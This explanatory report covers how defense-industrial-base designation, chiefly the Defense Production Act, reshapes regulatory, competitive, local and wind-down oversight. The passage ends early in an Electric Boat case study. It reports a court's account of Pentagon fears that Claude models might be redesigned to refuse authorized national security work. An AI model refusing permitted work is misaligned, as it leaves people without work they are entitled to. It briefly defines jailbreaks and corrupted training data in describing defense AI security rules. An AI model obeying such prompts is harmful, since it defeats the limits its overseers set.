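# What Happens to Oversight When an Industry Is Declared Part of the Defense Industrial Base

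## What it means to declare an industry part of the defense industrial base

The defense industrial base consists of the companies and plants that supply a country's military. It includes missile makers and submarine yards, as well as the civilian firms those suppliers depend on, such as steel mills, chip plants, chemical works and telephone networks. Many of these civilian firms sell mostly to ordinary customers, and for long periods the government treats them much like any other business. A war, a shortage or a foreign rival can then lead officials to declare an industry, a project or a single company essential to national defense. Afterwards, different rules may apply to it, and the ways it is financed and sells to the government may change.

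A designation is an official act that declares an industry part of the defense industrial base. It can be a statute, a presidential finding, a place on a list or a contract. Designation can change oversight, the power of outside bodies to examine what a company does, judge it and require changes. A factory that the Pentagon cannot do without is harder to fine, break up, keep out of a county or close, but it may also have more inspectors than before. Which of these happens depends a good deal on the kind of designation.

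### The forms of designation

No single legal act puts an American industry into the defense industrial base. Four acts come close, but they are taken by different offices, and an industry can be subject to one without the others.

The mildest form of declaration is inclusion on the list of critical infrastructure sectors, which presidents have set by directive. The list covers parts of the economy whose failure would seriously harm the country, including energy, communications, chemicals, water and the defense industrial base itself. Each sector has a lead federal agency that shares warnings with companies and helps them plan for attacks and breakdowns. For the defense industrial base, that agency is the Defense Department, which is also the sector's biggest customer. Listing a sector does not give its companies money or require them to fill orders.

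A presidential finding under the Defense Production Act (DPA) has more force. The DPA, a 1950 law, lets the President prioritize orders, finance production and coordinate industry for national defense, but the President can use several of its powers only after finding in writing that certain conditions exist. In a June 11, 2026 memorandum to the Secretary of Defense about munitions and supply chains, President Trump wrote that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. One such sentence is enough to let the President use the relevant power. Similar findings in April 2026 covered natural gas and grid equipment.

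Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 offers another route. Under it, the Commerce Department investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security. If it finds that they do, the President can impose tariffs or quotas, as presidents have done for steel. Investigators may count an industry's general economic health as part of national security, so the product need not be used in weapons. Domestic producers gain protection from foreign competitors and take on no obligations in exchange.

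In the most common form, a company becomes a defense contractor by signing a contract or subcontract, without any finding about its industry. The contract opens the company's accounts to government auditors and imposes rules on cybersecurity and on who may handle sensitive information. Nearly all eligible Defense Department contracts also include a standard clause that subjects the company to priority orders under the DPA, according to *Reauthorization of the Defense Production Act*, a briefing by The Conference Board, a business membership group. Contractor status therefore adds scrutiny, but from a customer agency, meaning the military or intelligence body that buys from the industry and may also supervise it.

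A large industry can fall into several of these categories at once. The American steel industry has tariff protection and defense contracts, and primary metals are part of a sector on the infrastructure list.

### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could supply the Korean War. Four of its seven titles let the government requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let those four lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Titles I, III and VII remain.

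**Title I** lets an agency put a priority rating on a contract. The company that receives the rated order must accept it, with some exceptions, and fill it ahead of unrated work. If a steel mill has promised plate to a bridge builder for May and a Navy shipyard then sends a rated order that needs the same rolling time, the mill must fill the Navy's order first, and the bridge builder waits. The mill must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers for the materials it needs, so the duty can reach firms that have never dealt with the Pentagon.

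The Defense Department routinely uses these ratings. The Conference Board lists the B-2 bomber, Air Force One and mine-resistant vehicles among the beneficiaries. Civilian agencies use them too. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used ratings to speed the rebuilding of flood controls in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and the Biden administration used them in 2022 to get ingredients to makers of infant formula. Headwaters Wire, an AI-assisted news site, reports in *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) that the Interior Department issued its own procedures for rated energy orders in December 2026, and that willfully violating them is a crime.

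Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities among users. Presidents have rarely used this power, though FEMA did allocate scarce medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before the President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that meeting the defense need would otherwise cause real hardship in that market.

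**Title III** lets the President guarantee private loans, lend directly, and buy, promise to buy or subsidize output to create or preserve capacity that defense requires. The recipients are businesses in the United States and Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia and the United Kingdom. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Research Service analysis written for Congress, describes the checks on these powers. The President must first determine that certain conditions hold. Loans and guarantees totaling more than $50 million require written notice to the responsible congressional committees, and purchases and subsidies above that amount require an act of Congress.

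The President can waive most of these checks, including the vote in Congress on a large subsidy, in a national emergency or after deciding that a shortfall would severely impair national defense. Presidents use this power fairly regularly. Biden used it in February 2023 for certain supply chains, and Trump used it in each of the energy findings of April 2026.

Funding under the Defense Production Act (DPA) has grown quickly. Congress put $952 million into the Title III fund over the ten fiscal years to 2019, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service puts appropriations for DPA activities since fiscal 2020 at $13.1 billion or more, including $10 billion in pandemic money, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. The uses have changed as well. In July 2025 the rare-earth miner MP Materials announced that the department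 would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which put the government in line to become its largest shareholder. The company's filings cite section 303 of Title III, which covers purchases and subsidies but does not mention buying shares.

**Title VII** holds the definitions and a mixed set of other powers. Three of them bear directly on oversight.

The government can require any person to provide information it needs to administer the Act. Officials can use this power to map an industry in detail, down to suppliers the public has never heard of. They must keep most of what they learn confidential, so the government may learn far more about a designated industry while the industry's neighbors and customers learn nothing new.

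Section 708 covers voluntary agreements, in which competing companies coordinate at the government's request. Rivals who meet to divide up work or share production plans ordinarily risk prosecution under the antitrust laws, but section 708 gives them a defense against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims for what they do under an approved agreement. The memorandum of June 11 used the wording that opens this process. Five days later, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quoted Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary for industrial base policy, as saying the purpose was to let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude" on supply problems. The defense applies only if the Attorney General first finds, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that no arrangement less harmful to competition would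 achieve the agreement's purpose. A company loses the defense if it acted in order to break the antitrust laws.

Under section 707, a company owes no damages or penalties for the direct or indirect results of complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later strikes it down. The bridge builder in the example above could not collect from the mill for delivering the plate late. Courts have to decide how far the protection for indirect results extends, for example when a product made under a priority order injures people. The section provides only a defense against lawsuits. When makers of the herbicide Agent Orange settled with Vietnam veterans and asked the government to pay them back, the Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* that section 707 gave them no right to reimbursement.

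Title VII also gives the President alone the power to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. An interagency committee on foreign investment reviews such deals through a process separate from the rest of the Act.

### How "national defense" widened

Every power in the Act depends on what counts as national defense. The 1950 definition covered the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly concerned with national defense". The definition's limits were vague, but it focused mainly on the military.

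Congress has added to the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense since the end of the Cold War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the main additions were emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and aid to foreign countries' critical infrastructure in 2009. The current definition also covers energy production, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". The 2003 amendment ties the Act to the infrastructure list described above. A sector can be listed because a cyberattack on it would hurt the public, and protecting it then counts as national defense under the Act.

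Both parties have used this latitude. The Biden administration invoked the Act for heat pumps and solar panels, to which some Republicans objected, and the Trump administration has invoked it for coal plants and refineries. The Biden administration's use has a firmer legal basis than it might seem, because the statute itself favors renewable energy, an oddity Farber (2026) discusses in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*. A Senate bill in the current Congress would add housing to the definition. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Defenders of the Act reply that nobody can list future emergencies in advance, and the formula shortage is a fair example. Yet Grabow's description of the trend is hard to dispute. Each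 amendment has made it easier to designate an industry that sells nothing to the armed forces, and the Pentagon has threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic.

### Contracts outside the normal rules

Designation can also change the government's contract terms with a single company. Normally a contractor that bids too low must absorb the loss, and an official may not raise the price without getting something in return. But under Public Law 85-804, the President can authorize agencies with defense functions to sign contracts, change them and pay in advance, without regard to most other contract law, whenever this would "facilitate the national defense".

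Agencies use the power in two main ways. They can grant relief by amending a contract in the company's favor with nothing in return, typically because its losses threaten production that the military needs. They can also grant indemnity, a promise that the government will cover claims arising from unusually hazardous work, such as handling nuclear material or rocket propellant, for which private insurance is too small or does not exist. Unlike Section 707 of the DPA, which stops a claim, an indemnity still lets an injured person sue and win. The company has less to fear from losing because taxpayers cover the claim. Congress requires notice to its committees of the largest commitments.

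A company can benefit without an industry-wide designation if an agency will say that the company's survival, or its willingness to take on the work, serves national defense.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no close equivalent of the DPA. It marks industries as strategic mainly by controlling who can own companies in them. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking a large stake in a company in listed sensitive sectors, including defense, energy, communications, computing hardware and artificial intelligence. Ministers can then block the deal or attach conditions. The government also holds a golden share in a few companies, which lets it veto specified decisions whatever its economic stake. It has one in BAE Systems, which makes submarines, and one in Rolls-Royce, which makes submarine reactors, to guard against foreign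 control.

National security remains a matter for EU member states, and the EU treaties let them set aside common-market rules to protect their arms industries. In civilian industries, the EU designates individual projects. Under its laws on critical raw materials and clean technology, a mine or factory can be named a "strategic project", which brings faster permits and a presumption that the project serves the public interest. The European Chips Act is more similar to Title I: in a declared supply crisis, the European Commission can require chipmakers that have accepted this kind of support to prioritize certain orders.

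### Where the Act stands in December 2026

Most of the DPA's powers have always had an expiry date. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and in the past 40 years has let it lapse at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. Since the second lapse, Congress has extended it only for short periods. The first extension ran to January 30, 2026, and the next, in the annual defense authorization act, ran to September 30. Section 2004 of the stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved the date to December 11, 2026. President Trump signed that law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

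Meanwhile, the administration was using the Act heavily. In October 2026 it announced DPA money for a gas pipeline, a transmission upgrade and an oil refinery, and then, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported, another $150 million to raise gasoline and diesel output. At the start of December, it was still unclear what would happen after December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described another stopgap, into February or March, as the most likely course for federal spending. The last stopgap included the DPA's date, and the next could extend it.

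If Congress did not renew the Act, the government would lose the power to issue new priority orders and most of its power to lend and subsidize. The shield for companies that had obeyed earlier orders (Section 707), the antitrust defense (Section 708) and the review of foreign takeovers would stay in force because they have no expiry date.

The main proposal for a longer renewal is the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. Members introduced it in February, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The Congressional Research Service's analysis shows that its changes work in opposing directions.

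Some provisions of the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit the President's powers. He could use priority orders only to address a national emergency that he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Read literally, this limit would cover the routine priority ratings on military contracts, which today require no emergency. How much it would restrain a President is less clear, because he can declare a national emergency on his own authority. The bill would also limit control of the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days.

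The government could not use the Act to bring its stake in a company to 15 percent or more. It could buy a smaller stake only if the company could not raise the capital privately on reasonable terms, and it would have to sell as soon as commercially feasible. No company could receive Title III aid if the President, the Vice President, members of the committee that coordinates DPA use or their close relatives held 20 percent or more of it. Control of the DPA Fund would pass from the Secretary of Defense, whose department is the largest customer, to the Secretary of the Treasury.

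Other provisions would loosen the Act. The fund could carry over $2 billion a year instead of $750 million. Large purchases and subsidies would require only notice to congressional committees, not an act of Congress, though the President could no longer waive that notice. The definition of national defense would expand again to include public health emergencies. The change that matters most for civilian oversight has drawn less attention than the equity limits. It would let the President "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed the purchase of critical technologies and minerals, or the permitting of infrastructure needed to produce them. The bill does not define "relevant" or name the permits he could waive.

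In June 2026 much the same text went to the House Rules Committee (2026) as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill. Palmer's (2026) competing *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have extended the existing Act to 2031 without other changes. Neither had become law by September, when Congress chose the ten-week extension.

### Four measures of oversight

Oversight is too broad a word to test against cases, so it helps to divide it into four things that an outsider can observe.

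Regulatory scrutiny is oversight by civilian regulators, the public bodies that enforce rules on safety, pollution, competition or consumer protection and are not the industry's customers. For example, a state inspector might measure the smoke from a steel mill and fine the owner. Unlike an agency that buys the steel, the inspector has no stake in whether it arrives on time.

Competition disciplines a company by letting its buyers go elsewhere. When a telephone carrier raises its prices, a household can switch to another, if another exists and the two have not agreed to charge the same. Antitrust enforcement is meant to preserve both conditions. Section 232 tariffs and section 708 agreements affect this check most directly, because the tariffs reduce competition from foreign rivals and the agreements allow domestic rivals to cooperate.

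Local accountability is the power of states, counties, towns and residents to permit, inspect, tax, sue or refuse a facility. A county board uses this power when it holds a hearing on a proposed warehouse and votes it down. The Constitution Pipeline, planned to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York, involves a defense designation, and New York officials have opposed it. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration committed $42 million of DPA money in October 2026 to help finish the pipeline. A state can still refuse a permit to a subsidized project, but it would then be blocking something the President has called essential to national defense.

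Wind-down is the orderly closing, idling, sale or pausing of a plant, product or company. For example, a carmaker might shut a slow factory, give the workers notice and sell the machines. Wind-down belongs among the measures of oversight because the other three depend on it. A regulator's last sanction is an order to stop, a losing competitor is supposed to leave the market, and a town that sues a polluter may want the plant gone. If the government needs a plant to stay open, its owner can take all of these threats less seriously.

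## The main views of what designation does to oversight

People disagree about whether a company the government needs can ignore its regulators, rivals and neighbors. Some think designation shields companies, while others think its main effect is to give the president more power over them. Defense officials and some AI developers accept that designation loosens oversight but argue that this makes the country safer. Procurement lawyers tend to think oversight moves from civilian agencies to military ones, which may be stricter. Many writers hold parts of more than one view.

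### Designation as a shield for companies

Antitrust scholars, environmental groups and critics of the technology industry argue that designation protects companies. Much of their case is that the government has little bargaining power over a sole supplier because it can't threaten to buy elsewhere. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, describe this problem in weapons buying. After paying one contractor for years to develop a system, the government has spent too much to start again, and few other companies could take over. It therefore keeps signing contracts with the same company even when the work is late, over budget or faulty. They write that a sole supplier can charge more, demand concessions and operate in its private markets "with relative impunity because the government has no alternatives".

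Civilian regulators oversee those private markets. Suppose one company makes a radar part that the Air Force cannot get elsewhere, and also overcharges airports for other equipment. An antitrust case could end in a breakup that interrupts the supply of the part. The Air Force would then have a reason to ask the Justice Department for leniency, and the company would have a reason to encourage the request, since leniency would give it a protection that no statute provides.

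Sitaraman and Pascal worry that favored companies may escape rules on market structure, such as those that stop a company from using its hold on one market to take over another, but they do not suggest that these companies escape tax law or workplace safety rules. They also worry about suppliers that defy the government, and give Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine as an example.

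Environmental groups point to formal exemptions. In July 2025 President Trump gave industrial plants two-year waivers from Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, called the waivers a "literal free pass for polluters". Sarah Buckley, an NRDC attorney, said in the Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* that "No president gets to decide which companies obey the law." In *A Free Pass to Polluters*, the NRDC complains that a company only had to email the EPA to request a waiver, and that the president offered no explanation beyond vague references to national security and unavailable technology.

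One steelmaker's *Coke Ovens Rule Presidential Exemption Request* (2025) shows how a company can use an earlier designation to argue for an exemption. The company reminded officials that the Pentagon had funded several steel projects under Title III of the Defense Production Act, including a 2020 agreement to increase steel plate output. It then listed the national security interests that an exemption from the pollution rule would serve.

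In technology, the argument is usually about a race with China. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, writes that this framing presents any call for accountability as an attack on the national interest and makes AI companies seem "too strategically important" to fail. According to the institute, the industry used the argument against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust bills and an AI accountability bill. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, calls the argument "a shield against regulation". A speaker quoted by PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, said that companies now present themselves as "quasi national champions" and ask enforcers to hold off for that reason, although the antitrust laws contain no such defense.

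The shield view does not easily explain cases in which strategic companies lose. The AI Now Institute itself calls the race a "double-edged sword" for some of them, because export controls have closed a huge foreign market to the chipmaker Nvidia and left it and the cloud company Oracle deeply unhappy. Officials cut off both companies' sales even though they consider the industry vital.

### Designation as a power for presidents

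Market liberals see an apparent favor to a company as a decision by officials, who can withhold it from the next company or use the same law against the first. Grabow argues that administrations of both parties have been able to "subsidize favored industries" because Congress has kept widening the definition of national defense. Reason, another libertarian outlet, makes the same complaint in *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning*. The R Street Institute's *What's the Defense Production Act and Why Do We Care?* concedes that the Act may have a place in wartime but says its "expansive and ambiguous authority" too often makes it a politician's first resort.

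One argument is that designation gives the president influence over companies without having to give them many commands. On this account, Congress writes a vague condition into a law and leaves the president to decide whether it holds. Judges hesitate to second-guess a finding about national security. Congress could reverse the finding, but it would normally have to pass a law that the same president could veto. The affected companies depend on officials for money, permits and orders, so they have good reason not to object.

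Recent events give this account some support. The push for more oil in October 2026 rested on a presidential determination that energy shortfalls were a risk to national defense (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Press (2026) reports in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* that the Pentagon has also bought shares in important suppliers without ever stating its legal basis, and finds the likely justifications unconvincing.

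The complaint predates the present administration. Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser who favors using the Act, gives several examples in the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. When President Obama used it to help the Navy buy biofuel, Senator John McCain called this an "alarming departure" from its traditional use. In 2001, when California was seeking help under the Act with power shortages that critics blamed on bad management, Senator Phil Gramm warned that officials, including state officials, might invoke national security to cover for their policy failures. Schadlow also found no complete list of the Act's uses, which makes it hard for Congress to oversee them.

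The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* applies the argument to AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on the Act, and the group said this would make the executive branch "a gatekeeper for AI". The group also doubted that AI could soon pose the dangers the order described, since no model had yet matched a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad. Models have since passed that mark, but the objection to presidential power does not depend on their capabilities.

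Courts and Congress have checked presidents more often than this view implies. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952. During the Korean War, Congress had to renew the DPA every year, and Bell notes in *Defense Production Act 1950-2020* that Congress changed and limited the Act's powers while the fighting went on. In 2026, two courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's decision to label the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk. Such a label is nearly the reverse of the designations described so far, because it excludes a company from defense work. In August a federal judge in California found one label to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label issued under a different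 rule (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The rulings suggest that the outcome of a challenge depends heavily on which statute officials choose.

### Oversight as a cost to security

People who put security first accept that designation loosens oversight, and many of them support it for that reason. They see slow permits and overlapping rules as a burden that foreign rivals do not bear. In their view, each year of delay helps those rivals gain ground and gives China time to build plants that American inspectors cannot enter.

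The Trump administration has put this view into official documents. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order, lists AI data centers among the projects needed to keep the country's lead in technologies essential to its security, and promises to speed their construction by "easing Federal regulatory burdens". The White House defended the July 2025 pollution waivers in similar terms, saying they would let critical industries "continue to operate uninterrupted" without paying to meet requirements that were in some cases unattainable.

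Some AI developers agree, at least about permits. Anthropic published proposals for faster permitting in 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2024 article that Sitaraman and Pascal quote that either the United States and its allies will lead in AI or authoritarian governments will, and "there is no third option".

Schadlow's evidence is better than warnings of this kind because she cites things that were built. The Truman administration used the new Act to expand American aluminum production, which rose from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million by 1954. Nitrogen capacity rose from 1.6 million tons to 2.9 million over about the same period. Mine-resistant vehicles got the highest priority rating in 2007, when roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq.

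Schadlow wants the government to use the Act only for a few clearly military purposes, and she warns that without a plan it will become a program that benefits particular companies without strengthening the industrial base. Many of the obstacles she lists are inside the government. Contracting offices are small and scattered, some agencies lack people who can judge a project, and responsibility for the Act is split among departments and congressional committees.

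The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued in January 2026, goes further, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Alignment means how reliably a system does what its makers and users intend. The strategy directs officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war and creates a Barrier Removal Board to remove whatever slows them down.

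Critics such as Sitaraman and Pascal agree that the United States needs to lead in AI, but they think that companies with neither competitors nor regulators will stop innovating, so protecting them would slow the country down. The disagreement is partly about which harm is easier to see. A late warship or an unbuilt plant shows up in a budget or a news story, but the better product that a protected company never had to make does not.

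### Oversight in other hands

Lawyers who advise defense contractors, by contrast, say their clients complain of too many rules, and the rules have lately been growing. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), warns companies that want to sell AI to the military about the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. In the act, Congress told the Defense Department to write cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI and add them to its existing framework, which includes a program that certifies how well contractors protect sensitive information. The standards are likely to reach small suppliers deep in the supply chain.

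A company that falsely certifies compliance with these rules to win a contract can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. Freshfields reports a steady run of settlements during 2025 with contractors that had accepted cybersecurity requirements without meeting them. A company that cannot comply loses the business altogether and is, in Freshfields' words, "locked-out of the Defense Industrial Base".

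The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the act's requirements for AI. Section 1512 requires a security policy for every AI system the Defense Department uses, covering risks such as corrupted training data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its limits. Section 1513 turns security standards into purchasing requirements. Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models, with testing procedures, performance standards and a check against the department's ethical principles. Section 1532 bans AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, though the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers.

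Civilian law has few comparable federal rules. Kraus observes that most significant federal lawmaking on AI happens inside the annual defense bill. An AI developer that becomes a defense contractor may therefore face closer examination than one that sells only to the public. Companies that are not contractors may also be affected. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Defense Department buys more technology than any other federal agency, so the terms it demands can become de facto rules well beyond military systems.

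*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls the use of procurement contracts to govern military AI "regulation by contract" and finds it "profoundly inadequate". Unlike a statute, a contract binds only the parties who sign it and does not go through public debate. In an ordinary procurement dispute, the contractor usually has to keep working and seek money later. Many of the new AI deals appear to be "other transactions", a flexible kind of agreement that falls outside the standard procurement rules and the law on contract disputes. These agreements include safeguards and remedies only if the two sides write them in.

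An agency that writes the rules for its own purchases can also relax them. According to *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a comment on the Pentagon's January strategy, the department treats security authorizations, testing and contracting procedures as obstacles that the new board may waive. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, warned that a defense bill would reduce the cost data contractors must disclose and the testing of whether their products work. Kraus thinks the department may apply the new assessment framework with less emphasis on safety than its text suggests.

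### Where the views part

The four camps disagree on five points, and on some of them they are measuring different things.

One disagreement is whether designation removes scrutiny or moves it elsewhere. Counting inspections will not settle this, because a contractor can gain a cybersecurity auditor and lose a pollution inspector in the same year. The auditor checks whether a foreign government could steal the company's designs, and has no reason to measure its emissions. The two also report to different people. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, find that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems, such as what kinds it buys and whether they are safe, often stay hidden from Congress and the public. The shield view and the procurement lawyers' view could therefore both be right about the same company. A fair test is whether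 anyone still checks what the civilian regulator used to check, and publishes the results.

The camps look at different markets when they judge competition. Toh and Ayoub show that a growing share of Pentagon money for AI goes to a handful of companies, and that the data firm Palantir and the drone maker Anduril have grown faster than most comparable contractors. Critics see this as concentration, but Anduril was founded only in 2017, so the figures could also mean that military spending has helped newcomers compete with older weapons makers. Writers who put security first compare countries instead. The R Street Institute's *Putting American AI Innovation First in Antitrust* cites the long antitrust case against Xerox, which lowered prices for American customers and, in the paper's account, handed the copier market to Japanese companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust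 and National Security* adds that breaking up an AI company, or making it share data, could disrupt the processes the government uses to oversee it.

People disagree less about whether communities lose their say than about whether they should. Environmental groups see waivers as bypassing the people who live nearby, and several sued over the exemptions for coke ovens, as the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental and Community Groups File Lawsuit* describes. The data center order rests on the view that local and environmental review causes much of the delay. It presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. The order leaves state permits and county zoning alone, so communities lose only part of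 their say. Military contracts do not make up for this loss, because residents are not parties to them.

If a designated company considers closing, critics such as the AI Now Institute predict that the government will rescue it, and market liberals expect officials to use the government's money or shares to influence the decision. Supporters of the Act reply that Congress wanted to preserve production capacity, since a closed mill or shipyard is slow to replace in a war. Britain took control of the Scunthorpe steelworks in 2025 to stop its owner from shutting the blast furnaces. Procurement lawyers add that the government can usually end a contract whenever it likes, but a contractor in a dispute normally has to keep working, so a company may find it hard to stop even if nobody has nationalized or subsidized it.

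The last point is whether AI resembles the older industries. Sitaraman and Pascal compare it directly to weapons contracting and expect the same dependence on a few suppliers, but there are reasons to doubt the comparison. A submarine yard has one main customer, whereas an AI developer sells mostly to businesses and the public, and could in principle give up its defense work and survive. A shipyard also cannot alter a submarine that is already at sea, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can update or restrict it overnight. The court that upheld the label on Anthropic took this possibility into account. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might redesign its Claude models to refuse national security work that the department considered authorized. This control gives an AI supplier more leverage than a steel mill had, and gives the government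 more reason to want power over the supplier.

### Why the cases are hard to read

It is hard to test these views by comparing an industry's oversight before and after designation, because governments do not choose industries at random. They act when a war has emptied the stockpiles, when only one or two suppliers remain, or when the last suppliers are going bankrupt, and each of these would change oversight even without designation.

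If an industry was already declining, comparing it before and after designation can be misleading. Imagine an industry of ten companies that loses one every two years to foreign competition. When five are left, the government declares the industry essential to national defense. Ten years later two remain. On the earlier trend none would have survived, so designation may have saved two. A historian who looked only at the count before and after would instead conclude that designation had cut the number of competitors by more than half. Similarly, if demand had already begun to recover when the government stepped in, designation would get credit for a revival it did not cause.

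War also makes the effects of designation harder to isolate. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on munitions came after a war with Iran had strained American stocks, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). A government at war would hurry, keep more secrets and place bigger orders even without the DPA. Schadlow's best example has the same problem. The Act may have doubled aluminum production in the 1950s, but the Korean War and the rearmament that followed created great demand for aircraft, and companies might have built many of the same smelters anyway to meet it.

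Federal funding may also weaken oversight, and its effect can be hard to separate from that of a project's importance to national security. Under the data center order, a project can qualify if it costs $500 million, needs more than 100 megawatts of new power, protects national security or is chosen by one of four cabinet secretaries. The order calls for officials to offer qualifying projects loans, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements, and it directs the EPA to help speed their permits by changing its rules. If oversight of such a project later proves weak, the cause could be its importance to national security. It could equally be that officials dislike fining a company in which the government has invested, as might happen with a subsidized stadium. A narrower definition of national defense would help in the first case, and stricter conditions on federal money would help in the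 second.

Companies also seek out designation, so it may not be what causes lighter oversight. A steelmaker with skilled lobbyists might have won lighter rules anyway, and national security may have been the most useful argument available. Presidents who want less regulation in general might also have loosened the rules without designation. The EPA was already reconsidering its coke oven rule when the steelmaker asked for a waiver, as the company noted in its request, so a company without a waiver might have escaped the same requirements a little later.

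The literature also lacks a good body of data. Schadlow reports that no one has comprehensively assessed the Defense Production Act's effect on the industrial base, and that few studies trace the effect of its money on any sector over time. The counts that exist cover different periods and different parts of the Act. The Defense Department reported four Title III projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024, while the Government Accountability Office estimated about 208 Title III investments in defense suppliers from fiscal 2018 to 2024. With no full list to sample from, writers turn to cases that became famous because something dramatic happened. Routine priority orders that changed nothing about a company's oversight hardly appear in the literature.

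Some kinds of evidence are stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. One is a law that requires a defense finding. The president can grant an air pollution waiver only after finding that it serves national security, so the waiver depends on that finding, whatever else might have weakened the rule. The reasons officials gave at the time also help, especially in private letters they did not expect the public to read. The best evidence is a case in which the defense role stayed much the same but the outcome changed. AT&T was an important military supplier for decades. It kept its manufacturing arm when it settled an antitrust suit in 1956, but agreed to a breakup, over the Pentagon's objections, when it settled another in 1982.

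## Does scrutiny disappear or change hands? Submarine yards and telephone surveillance

Two of the four views lead to opposite predictions about a company that the military cannot easily replace. If designation shields companies, prosecutors and regulators should treat it leniently, but if oversight moves to the customer, auditors should be busier there than at an ordinary firm. The predictions are hard to compare because "scrutiny" can mean how closely anyone examines a company, who examines it, or whether the public can see the results. For example, a shipyard can have auditors on site every day who all answer to its only customer and publish little.

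### Electric Boat's claims against the Navy

Between 1971 and 1973 the Navy ordered 18 Los Angeles-class nuclear attack submarines from Electric Boat, a division of General Dynamics with its main yard in Groton, Connecticut. By 1976 the work was late and far over budget. The Congressional Research Service's *General Dynamics Corp* (1985), a chronology drawn from press accounts, notes that each side accepted some of the blame. The Navy mostly faulted the yard's managers, while the yard complained of incomplete plans and repeated design changes.

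A shipbuilder that thinks its customer caused extra costs can file a claim for them. Electric Boat claimed $220 million in February 1975 and another $544 million in December 1976. A year later it told the Navy that the total might reach $843 million. In March 1978, with talks stalled and 15 of the 18 submarines still undelivered, General Dynamics gave 30 days' notice that it would stop work. Abraham Ribicoff, a senator from Connecticut, helped win more time, and the two sides settled in June.

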